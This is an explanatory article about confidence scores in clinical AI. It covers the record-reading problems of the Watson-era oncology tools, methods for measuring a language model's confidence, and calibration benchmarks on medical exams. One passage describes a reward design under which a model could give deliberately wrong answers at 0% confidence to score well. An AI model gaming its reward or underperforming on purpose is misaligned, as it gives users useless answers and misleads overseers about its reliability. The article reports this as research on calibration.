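In a STAT investigation that Scientific American reprinted, Chin said her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to process the acronyms, shorthand, mistakes and varied writing styles in medical records. She said getting a machine to read the records was "a lot harder than anyone thought".

Her team also had to work out how to test the safety of a digital treatment adviser, comply with regulations and fit it into the working day of doctors and nurses. She did not describe a solution. She called the lack of patients a showstopper. She wanted to find subgroups who responded unusually well to a treatment or had unusual side effects, and for that even 10,000 people with lung cancer "is still not a very big number". If doctors divided them by five stages, four genetic types and five treatment histories, they would have 100 groups averaging 100 people, and a side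 effect that affects one person in 50 would appear about twice in each. The Advisor's first disease was much rarer, and Dinsmore says MD Anderson treated about 300 cases of it a year.

Dinsmore doubts this account. Chin had told the auditors that outside pilots never happened because of "a lack of engagement or interest" from partners and the time needed for security and compliance reviews. Dinsmore also argues that messy records can't have caused the project to fail, because the team would not then have asked to add more cancers. He adds that a shortage of data was obvious from the start.

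The point about the shortage is fair, at least for a project meant to discover new patterns. But Chin's explanations don't have to conflict. Partners' reluctance could explain why no other hospital tried the Advisor, while trouble reading records could explain why it was hard to get working in Houston. A decision to expand is also weak evidence that the reading problem was under control, and the team's later results suggest that part of it was not.

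IBM called Watson for Oncology a separate effort and told STAT that cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated it before hospitals used it. The two products also handled records differently. IBM said Watson for Oncology could extract and summarise a lot of text, but a clinician had to verify the result. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details. People make typing errors too, but the nurse had at least looked at each fact before Watson used it.

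### The leukaemia and lung cancer results

The developers presented their first results in an abstract, *MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor Powered By IBM Watson* (2014). They tested a web-based prototype on 200 leukaemia cases and reported an overall accuracy of 82.6%, with 2.9% false positives and 0.4% false negatives. A live evaluation was still under way.

These percentages can't be shares of the 200 patients. A false-negative rate of 0.4% would be less than one person, and no whole number of patients out of 200 comes to 82.6%. The researchers may have counted treatment options, several per patient. In that case, the 0.4% rate is less impressive than it looks, and we can't tell from the figures how many patients received at least one bad suggestion.

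The fuller report is *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, published in *The Oncologist*. By then the Advisor summarised a patient's history, recommended treatment options and advised on the patient's management. The researchers used old records throughout and established correct answers for about 1,000 patients. The paper is useful because they tested the reading of records separately from the recommendations.

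| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts that don't depend on time, such as the diagnosis | F1 of 90% to 96% |
| Extracting facts that depend on time, such as the sequence of past treatments | F1 of 63% to 65% |
| Suggesting approved treatments | 99.9% recall, 88% precision |
| Finding clinical trials the patient could join | 97.9% recall, 96.9% precision |

Recall is the share of the correct items that a system finds. F1 combines it with precision, the share of its output that is correct:

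F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 of about 64% could mean that 64% of the treatment history the Advisor extracted was right and that it found 64% of what was there. It could also mean that 90% of what it extracted was right but it missed half of the history (2 × 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.64). Wrong extractions put false events into the patient's history, and missed ones leave real events out. Either error can lead to the wrong drug, because the next cancer treatment often depends on what the patient has already had and whether it worked. Doctors also disagree most about second and third treatments and have the least evidence for them, according to STAT. A doctor may therefore find it hard to recognise bad advice about these treatments.

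The Advisor misread many treatment histories but still found 99.9% of the correct options. This may be because the list of approved treatments depended mostly on the diagnosis and other stable facts, which it read well. The Advisor may also have achieved high recall by making long lists. At 88% precision, about one suggestion in eight was wrong according to the researchers' answer key. That may be tolerable for a specialist who wants a reminder of the possibilities, but the Advisor was meant for oncologists outside specialist centres, who might find it harder to spot the wrong suggestions.

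The Advisor had an advantage over Watson for Oncology, whose trainers struggled to keep up with new treatments. The review *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence Based on Electronic Health Records* notes that the Advisor's lung cancer model could accommodate changes to the list of approved therapies.

The paper's abstract reports no confidence figures for the extracted facts, so it doesn't show whether the Advisor assigned lower confidence to the treatment histories it got wrong.

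### How a misread record affects the score

A recommendation can deserve high confidence for the patient described in the computer and be wrong for the patient in the room. Imagine an adviser that needs five facts: the diagnosis, the stage, a genetic test result, kidney function and the drugs already given. It reads each of the first four correctly for 95% of patients and the drug history for 65%, and the errors are unrelated. All five facts are then right for

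0.95⁴ × 0.65 ≈ 0.53, or 53% of patients

Suppose the recommendation is right 90% of the time when all the facts are right. When at least one is wrong, it is right half the time, since many mistakes don't change the treatment. Overall it is right for

0.53 × 0.90 + 0.47 × 0.50 ≈ 0.71, or 71% of patients

If the developers calibrated the score on records that people had corrected by hand, the screen would show 90%, which is 19 percentage points too high. Calibrating on records the system had read itself would fix the average, but the screen would then show 71% for every patient, without identifying those whose records the system had misread.

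A better design would carry the doubt about the record into the recommendation. Say the notes are ambiguous, and there is a 65% chance that the patient has never had a certain drug. If so, the drug has a 90% chance of being the right choice; if the patient has already had it and it failed, the chance is 10%. The score should be

0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.62, or 62%

The system could also ask the doctor whether the patient has had the drug, which would settle the matter in seconds. Both approaches require a well-calibrated confidence score for each extracted fact and another for the final recommendation.

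### What a clinical safety audit would have examined

An auditor concerned with safety would have started by checking how accurately the Advisor read patient records. Clinicians would have written out the histories of a random sample of patients by hand, without seeing the Advisor's versions, and then compared the two fact by fact. The auditor would have counted mistakes that could change the treatment, such as missing an allergy or an earlier drug that failed, separately from harmless ones, and checked whether the Advisor had been less confident about the facts it got wrong. The clinicians would have had to repeat the comparison after the move to Epic, because good results on ClinicStation records are weak evidence of accuracy on records in a different format.

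The next step would be to run each patient through the Advisor twice, once with the facts it had extracted and once with the clinicians' corrected facts. In the example above, the recommendations would be right 71% of the time in the first run and 90% in the second, so misreading would account for 19 percentage points of the error and the recommending software for the other 10. The hospital would then know which part to repair. A test that used only corrected facts would miss the misreading errors, which cause most of the wrong recommendations in this example.

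Specialists would also have to grade the wrong suggestions by the harm they could do, which the 88% precision figure doesn't measure. The auditor would need to see how doctors used the advice and whether they noticed misread facts. The auditor would also need to find out who could switch the system off and who would investigate an injury.

Some of this testing also needed to happen at the community hospitals MD Anderson intended the Advisor for. Their doctors use different abbreviations, and a patient who has moved between clinics may have a treatment history spread across several sets of notes. MD Anderson did not pilot the Advisor outside its own hospital, so it had no results from the places where the Advisor was probably most likely to misread a patient's history.

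## Finding out how an assistant produces its confidence

A doctor who is told that an assistant is "80% confident" can't tell from that statement how the figure was produced. The company might have calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, counted how often repeated answers agreed, or trained a second program to spot mistakes. The model might also have generated "80%" the same way it generates any other text. These figures mean different things, and a hospital can reproduce only some of them without the company's help.

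### How a language model writes an answer

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often three or four characters long. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could add, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process with the longer text. The same question can therefore produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable token.

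Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, often by training it on example conversations and then using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check against a known solution. Many assistants also write a chain of reasoning before the final answer.

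### The probabilities of its words

The model has already calculated the token probabilities, so using them as a confidence score takes almost no extra computation. Software can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, or average them so that long answers don't automatically score lower. For a multiple-choice question, it only needs to compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

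In free text, this figure mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about the wording, as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out. For example, a model could give a probability of 40% to "Use drug A", 40% to "Drug A is the best choice" and 20% to "Use drug B". Neither sentence about drug A reaches 50%, though the model would recommend drug A 80% of the time.

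Reasoning also makes token probabilities less reliable as a measure of confidence. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the last few tokens get high probabilities even if the reasoning was poor. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with reasoning on and off. In one of them, a high answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

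Token probabilities have also become harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains how developers could get the probability of each token and of up to five likely alternatives. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer reports getting the probabilities with reasoning switched off. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's forum, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash supplied none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. The forum posts are users' reports about particular versions, so a buyer would have to test the version on offer.

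### A percentage stated on request

Anyone can ask an assistant how confident it is, which takes only a few more words. The model writes the percentage token by token, like the rest of its answer. Unless it has been trained to match these percentages to how often its answers are correct, it may largely be imitating how people write about their own certainty.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed six open models a question with an answer and asked for the likelihood, as a percentage, that the answer was correct. The percentage averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. The six models were better calibrated when the answer appeared as the user's.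 A doctor could try this with a commercial assistant by pasting its answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct, but the study did not include commercial assistants.

Researchers disagree about whether stated percentages are better than token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work in which stated percentages were better calibrated for models trained on human preferences. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, stated percentages did much worse, with a calibration error of 41 to 71 points, compared with 11 to 42 for token probabilities. Calibration error, the usual measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands of similar confidence.

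The test put stated percentages at a disadvantage because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately. A model that gave 90% each time would have a gap of 65 points, since only one option in four is right. Token probabilities for the four options can't add up to more than 100%, so they can't all be that high.

A developer with access to token probabilities can get a finer-grained confidence figure by averaging over the digits the model might have written, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does. If the model gave a 60% chance to a number in the eighties and a 40% chance to one in the fifties, its confidence, using the midpoint of each range, would be 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 73%. This average depends less on which digit the model happened to pick, but it still has to be calibrated.

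### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a doctor asks which drug to give a patient with an infection and poor kidney function, and software sends the question to the model ten times in separate conversations. Eight answers recommend drug A, one recommends drug B and one recommends drug C. The simplest confidence score is the share of answers that agree, which here is 80%.

Farquhar and colleagues developed a related measure, semantic entropy, which also takes account of how the other answers are spread. A language model first compares the answers and groups those that imply each other, so that different wordings of "use drug A" count as one meaning. The score is then

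SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of answers with one meaning. For the drug question,

SE = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The full version weights answers by their token probabilities, but the researchers found that counting them worked about as well. A user of a commercial assistant can therefore calculate the score by generating ten answers and comparing them.

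Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 for discrimination (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Semantic entropy is good at catching answers that change arbitrarily. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

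But the 80% in the drug example estimates how often the model recommends drug A. Asking 1,000 times would make that estimate more precise without showing whether drug A is right. The figure also depends on the temperature. If the model's probabilities for the three drugs are 80%, 10% and 10% at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares them before rescaling:

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.97

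Agreement would rise from 80% to 97% although nothing about the patient or the evidence had changed.

Now suppose a guideline replaced drug A with drug B last year, but most of the text the model learned from is older. The model has learned to recommend drug A, so its eight matching answers all repeat the same mistake. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight doctors who examined the patient independently.

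An 80% score could even be perfectly calibrated overall and still mislead this doctor. Say a tester collects 100 questions on which eight of ten answers agree. In 90 of them the medicine is settled, and the majority answer is right for 80. In the other ten the guideline has changed, and it is wrong every time. The total is 80 right out of 100, exactly as the score suggests, but for a question about a changed guideline the chance is zero. If half of a hospital's questions were of that kind, the majority answer would be right for only

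0.5 × (80 ÷ 90) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 44%

Agreement among sampled answers is related to accuracy in some models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question in more than 650 experiments. Base models that answered without reasoning were nearly always well calibrated. The researchers reason that if answers with 70% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the model could predict its training text better by giving those answers less often, so pretraining would tend to remove the gap. This applies only when the questions are like those in the training text and the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. A model that has to reason its way to an answer often can't make that prediction.

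Learned mistakes are a serious weakness of the method in practice. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 for discrimination on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on others. The low scores are almost inevitable, because 15 matching answers give the same entropy whether they are right or wrong. In larger models, the other errors became much rarer, but the consistent ones did not. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of only 0.58 on a test of common misconceptions.

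Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons. On one set of hard science questions, the rate at which two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out when the final answer was chosen by vote. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because the data came from students' separate runs with unrecorded model versions.

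### Probes and second models

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers and trains the probe to predict which of the model's answers are right. The version tested by Farquhar and colleagues used logistic regression, the method that produced Watson's confidence in its quiz answers. Once the probe is trained, each score takes almost no extra computation.

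Users of a commercial assistant can't build one, because the company doesn't release the assistant's internal activity. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 confidence methods for medical consultations. Of these, 16 need token probabilities or other internal data, so the paper could use them only on open models.

A probe measures how closely a model's internal activity during an answer resembles its activity during answers marked right in the probe's training set. It can catch some of the model's learned mistakes because the training set marks them wrong. On the misconceptions test where semantic entropy scored 0.58, probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. But Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on, and it averaged 0.69 overall.

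A second model can check the first one's answer instead. This requires at least one more answer, and anyone can do it by asking another company's assistant the same question. It measures whether the second model would accept the answer, which helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that they often do. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that the first model consistently got wrong.

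Their questions covered trivia and general science. Two assistants trained on the same outdated guidelines would probably share more mistakes. In the drug example, a second assistant that recommends drug B gives the doctor a good reason to check the current guideline, but one that also recommends drug A gives much weaker evidence that drug A is right.

### How preference training changes calibration

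OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares a model before and after training on human preferences. The average score on multiple-choice exams rose only slightly, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Later papers, including *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), cite the report as evidence that this training makes calibration worse.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used token probabilities to measure how post-training and the chat format affect calibration in newer models. Together, the two raised accuracy by almost 5 points but also raised calibration error by 15.8 points. Post-training caused 13.1 points of that increase, and the chat format caused the rest. Calibration error rose from 6 to 11 points in the largest Llama model, but from 6 to 42 in the smallest Gemma model.

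One explanation is that the systems that score answers during preference training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model to see which kind of training made it poorly calibrated. The base model and a version trained on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on preferences was not. Training a model to predict text penalises misplaced confidence, but rewarding it for answers people prefer does not necessarily do so.

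*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can also make models more overconfident, at least in mathematics. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results, also from mathematics. After such training, a model's confidence before it started reasoning scored 0.32 for predicting which problems it would solve, so it tended to be more confident about the ones it got wrong. But its confidence over the finished reasoning was useful. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth of solutions was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. A buyer therefore needs to know both how and when an assistant measures its confidence.

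### Rewarding calibrated confidence and "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models optimised for such tests learn to guess, because guessing is the only way to score when they don't know the answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the stated confidence mattered:

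reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.40. The researchers trained a fairly small model on questions that require combining facts from several passages. They compared its stated confidence with estimates that other methods produced for an ordinarily trained version.

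| Source of confidence | Discrimination, same task | Calibration error, same task | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, ordinary training | 0.50 | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.72 | 36 points | 0.60 | 42 points |
| Probe | 0.55 | 10 points | 0.53 | 38 points |
| Second model trained as a checker | 0.66 | 7 points | 0.58 | 24 points |
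| Stated percentage, new reward | 0.69 | 3 points | 0.68 | 21 points |

The model trained with the new reward was almost as accurate on the training task as the ordinary model (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). The ordinary model's stated percentage was useless for telling right answers from wrong, so relabelling could not have made it useful. The ordinary model's token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated, but they ranked the answers best on the training task, so relabelling could have made them useful there. Even the best method was off by 21 points on new tasks, and a hospital's questions would be a new task for a model trained this way.

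*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some rewards encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward were only −(q − c)², where q is the model's stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that reported 70% confidence in an answer that was 70% likely to be right would score −0.21 on average, but one that gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. A model that always did the latter would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Damani and colleagues' formula removes this incentive by adding a point for a right answer.

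Other researchers score the model higher for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. One method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining when confidence is above 50%. The same threshold applied to a single *Jeopardy!* clue. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user state the required accuracy instead. For a target p, the basic penalty for a wrong answer is p ÷ (1 − p), which is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at 90%.

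An earlier attempt at this had failed because the training procedure compared answers to the same question and then divided the differences by their spread, so in a group of wrong answers and refusals, a penalty of 9 had the same effect as a penalty of 1. He and colleagues dropped the division. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, their smaller model declined 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy was still nine points below the 90% the user had asked for.

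Good calibration may not require a very large model. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with four billion parameters could match leading models on calibration, but not on accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. A review, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), concludes that rewards for expressing uncertainty reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

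### Watson's score and an assistant's percentage

| | Quiz-show Watson | Assistant's percentage in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Where the number comes from | A formula that combined scores for evidence | The process that writes the rest of the answer |
| What developers fitted it to | About 25,000 old quiz questions with an answer key | Possibly nothing, or general questions and mathematics |
| What it describes | One candidate answer | Often a whole reply, which may contain several claims |
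| If someone repeats the question | The same evidence gives the same number | The answer and the number can both change |

IBM fitted Watson's confidence formula to marked answers, so a confidence of 80% had a definite meaning. An assistant's stated confidence has a definite meaning only if somebody has fitted or checked it, and preference training may have pushed it upwards. Even a developer who used one of the new rewards may not have used any clinical questions.

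An explicit formula did not guarantee good medical advice, though. The answer key for Watson for Oncology recorded what a few doctors preferred, and a probe or checking model trained on the same labels would learn the same preferences. A hospital can also put its own questions to an assistant repeatedly and compare the stated confidence with the results, whereas Watson for Oncology showed its customers only three colours.

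The hospital would have to repeat the comparison after an update, because how often a model declines to answer can change. Anthropic reports in a 2026 system card that its Mythos 5.1 model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

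## Measuring whether an assistant's confidence tracks clinical correctness

Testers ask the assistant questions whose answers they know and record its confidence in each answer. They then group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share that was right. Most published results for medical assistants come from exam questions, because those have an answer key. The stronger models of 2025 and 2026 are usually better calibrated on such questions than their predecessors, but their confidence is much less reliable when none of the listed answers is right. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

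### Two figures from one table

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and only ever states one of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 9 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 5 points |

The full name of the calibration error discussed earlier is expected calibration error, or ECE. Each band's gap counts in proportion to its share of the answers:

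ECE = (0.60 × 10) + (0.30 × 15) + (0.10 × 5) = 11 points

A gap adds to the error whether the assistant was overconfident, as in the top two bands, or underconfident, as in the bottom one. Papers usually write the result as a fraction, here 0.11.

Chance also adds to the measured error. If an assistant states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time in the long run, the share right in a band of 100 answers will typically be about three points off. In a band of ten, it will typically be nine or ten points off, so a small test can make a well-calibrated assistant look poorly calibrated.

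The area under the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") measures discrimination. To draw the curve, a tester sets a confidence threshold and works out what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones would pass it. A threshold of 95% lets through 51 of the 75 right answers (68%) and 9 of the 25 wrong ones (36%). Lowering it to 75% lets through 92% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. Plotting these points and joining them gives a curve with an area of 0.66 beneath it. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one, as in the earlier treatment example, gives the same figure:

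(51 × 16 + 18 × 4 + ½ × (51 × 9 + 18 × 12 + 6 × 4)) ÷ (75 × 25) = 0.66

The answers most likely to hurt somebody are the nine that were wrong at 95% confidence. Neither figure counts these directly, so some researchers also report confident errors as a share of all answers, which here is 9%.

### Exam questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties, plus two rephrasings of each, for 1,965 in total. Each model had to divide 100% confidence among the four answer options.

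On average, the models gave 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o did better than most, with 64.4% and 59.0%, but its scores varied so much within each group that the five-point gap was of little use. If the scores followed bell curves, its discrimination would have been about 0.60. The weaker models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right, but its average confidence was about 76%, and it was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

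Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six newer models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a bank of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to have the model rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had calibration errors of about 6 points, half that of GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident.

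Calibration error varied even more by specialty than by model. Averaged over the six models, it was 4.1 points for skin diseases and 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, chance probably affected both figures, but it is unlikely to explain a 10-point difference. The researchers didn't control for question difficulty.

A calibration error of 10 points doesn't always mean at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, though they also say it does. The claim holds for an assistant that always states 100% and is right 90% of the time. But an assistant that always states 60% and is right 70% of the time has the same calibration error and never makes a confident mistake.

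*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder exam, MetaMedQA, to test metacognition, the ability to judge what one knows. It has 1,373 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and 277 of them have no correct medical option. The right choice is "None of the above" for 115 of these and "I don't know or cannot answer" for the other 162, including 100 about an organ that does not exist. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of the questions where it was the right choice.

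Two studies repeated the test on later models. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), published in May, compared GPT-5.5 with the small, older GPT-4.1-nano. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in late September on MetaMedQA and two other sets: PubMedQA, which has questions about what a research paper's abstract shows, and DiagnosisArena, which has difficult cases from medical journals to diagnose.

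| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA | 85.7% | 12.7 points | not given | Boie and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | MedMCQA | 90.4% | 9.4 points | not given | Boie and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | MedMCQA | 91.1% | 6.3 points | not given | Boie and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MedMCQA | 88.6% | 6.0 points | not given | Boie and colleagues |
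| GPT-4.1-nano | MetaMedQA | 56.4% | 27.6 points | 0.58 | *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* |
| GPT-5.5 | MetaMedQA | 84.9% | 6.2 points | 0.82 | *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* |
| GPT-6 Sol | MetaMedQA | 82.7% | 14.6 points | 0.80 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
| GPT-6 Sol | PubMedQA | 78.2% | 14.1 points | 0.73 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
| GPT-6 Sol | DiagnosisArena | 82.4% | 8.4 points | 0.77 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |

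A discrimination of about 0.8 is a real improvement on GPT-4o's score of roughly 0.60, so the newer models' confidence contains useful information, but they still make many mistakes with high confidence. On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 93.2% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 errors. Answers with confidence between 80% and 90% were right only 41.1% of the time, so a doctor who read "85%" as "probably right" would usually have been wrong.

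About three-quarters of GPT-6 Sol's errors came from the fifth of the questions that had no correct medical option. It made 30 errors where "None of the above" was correct and 148 where "I don't know" was. It got 94.6% of the ordinary questions right and 59 wrong. On ordinary exam questions, its average confidence of 97.3% was probably only a few points too high.

All these tests are public, so some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. That could make the models' accuracy and confidence look better than they would on a new patient.

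### Asking the same model differently

GPT-4o looks underconfident in one study and overconfident in another. It got 73.8% of Omar and colleagues' questions right with an average confidence of 63%. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) found that it got 78.4% of 500 MedMCQA questions right with an average confidence of 90.9%. The studies used different questions and also measured confidence differently. One study had GPT-4o divide 100% among four options, while the other had it give a single number for its chosen answer.

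Bentegeac and colleagues report in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) that when models stated their confidence as a single number, they typically gave figures between 80 and 100, often in steps of five. In smaller models, the figures stayed high whether or not the answers were right.

The wording has an even larger effect on how often a model correctly chooses "I don't know". When Griot and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might be unanswerable, it did so 44% to 52% of the time, up from 3.7%. In the two 2026 studies, the rates were 56.2% for GPT-5.5 and 8.6% for GPT-6 Sol. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse. The GPT-5.5 study also required the model to judge whether more information was needed, which may have served as a hint, while GPT-6 Sol received no warning. This difference in prompts also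 makes it unsafe to compare the two models' calibration errors.

A published score therefore describes a model together with its prompt. A hospital that buys an assistant usually gets the vendor's instructions along with the model, so it can't assume that a score for the model without those instructions applies to the assistant.

### When the right answer is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tested questions with no right medical answer by replacing the correct option in each of their 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 19.2%.

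| Model | Average confidence, original questions | Average confidence, right option removed | Wrong with confidence above 80%, original | Wrong with confidence above 80%, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 3.4% | 18.6% |

GPT-5 declined less often but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because its confidence fell further. Counting refusals alone would make it look more dangerous. Still, nearly one in five of its answers was both wrong and confident, over five times the share on the original questions.

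The test has a flaw that probably makes both models look worse. The patient description was unchanged, so it still contained enough information to work out the correct answer, even though that answer was not on the list. "None of the above" would have been a more accurate replacement. GPT-6 Sol chose that option correctly 73.9% of the time on MetaMedQA.

In a separate experiment, the researchers left the right option in place and added warnings that the details might be incomplete or ambiguous. GPT-5's average confidence stayed between 79.8% and 80.9%. The researchers count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the clinical facts were the same and accuracy hardly changed. If a model's confidence already matched its accuracy, as GPT-5's nearly did, becoming less confident would have made it less well calibrated. Removing facts about the patient is a better test.

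### Diagnosis without a list of options

Diagnosis is much easier with a list of options that is guaranteed to contain the answer, which doctors rarely get. OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, correctly diagnosed 61.9% of the DiagnosisArena cases when it chose from four options, and 31.1% when it had to produce its own diagnosis.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* removed the answer options and asked GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 for a diagnosis after revealing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information in each case. It used 171 invented patients, 231 doctor-patient conversations and 181 exam cases. Accuracy rose fairly steadily as the models received more information.

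GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose closely with its accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.98 in all three sets. This is encouraging, because an assistant should be less confident after one sentence than after a full history. But each correlation compares only six averages, so it doesn't show whether confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones among patients with complete histories. On the exam cases, stated confidence was poor at separating the two.

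Scores based on word probabilities had a different problem with medical terms. One model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a type of drug poisoning. It gave the first fragment of the name, "Ant", a very low probability, but once that was written, the rest was almost certain to follow. Averaging across the five fragments gave the wrong diagnosis a confidence of 75%.

Scores based on repeated answers are less reliable for rare diseases, for much the same reason as for changed guidelines. If the only symptom is a fever, a model trained on far more text about flu than about rarer diseases may answer "flu" nearly every time, even when the patient has one of those.

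These scores also varied from one set of patients to another. With Llama-3.1, the entropy of the word probabilities had a discrimination of 0.77 on the exam cases and 0.50, no better than chance, on the invented patients. A hospital that chose its method by testing it on exam questions could end up with a useless score.

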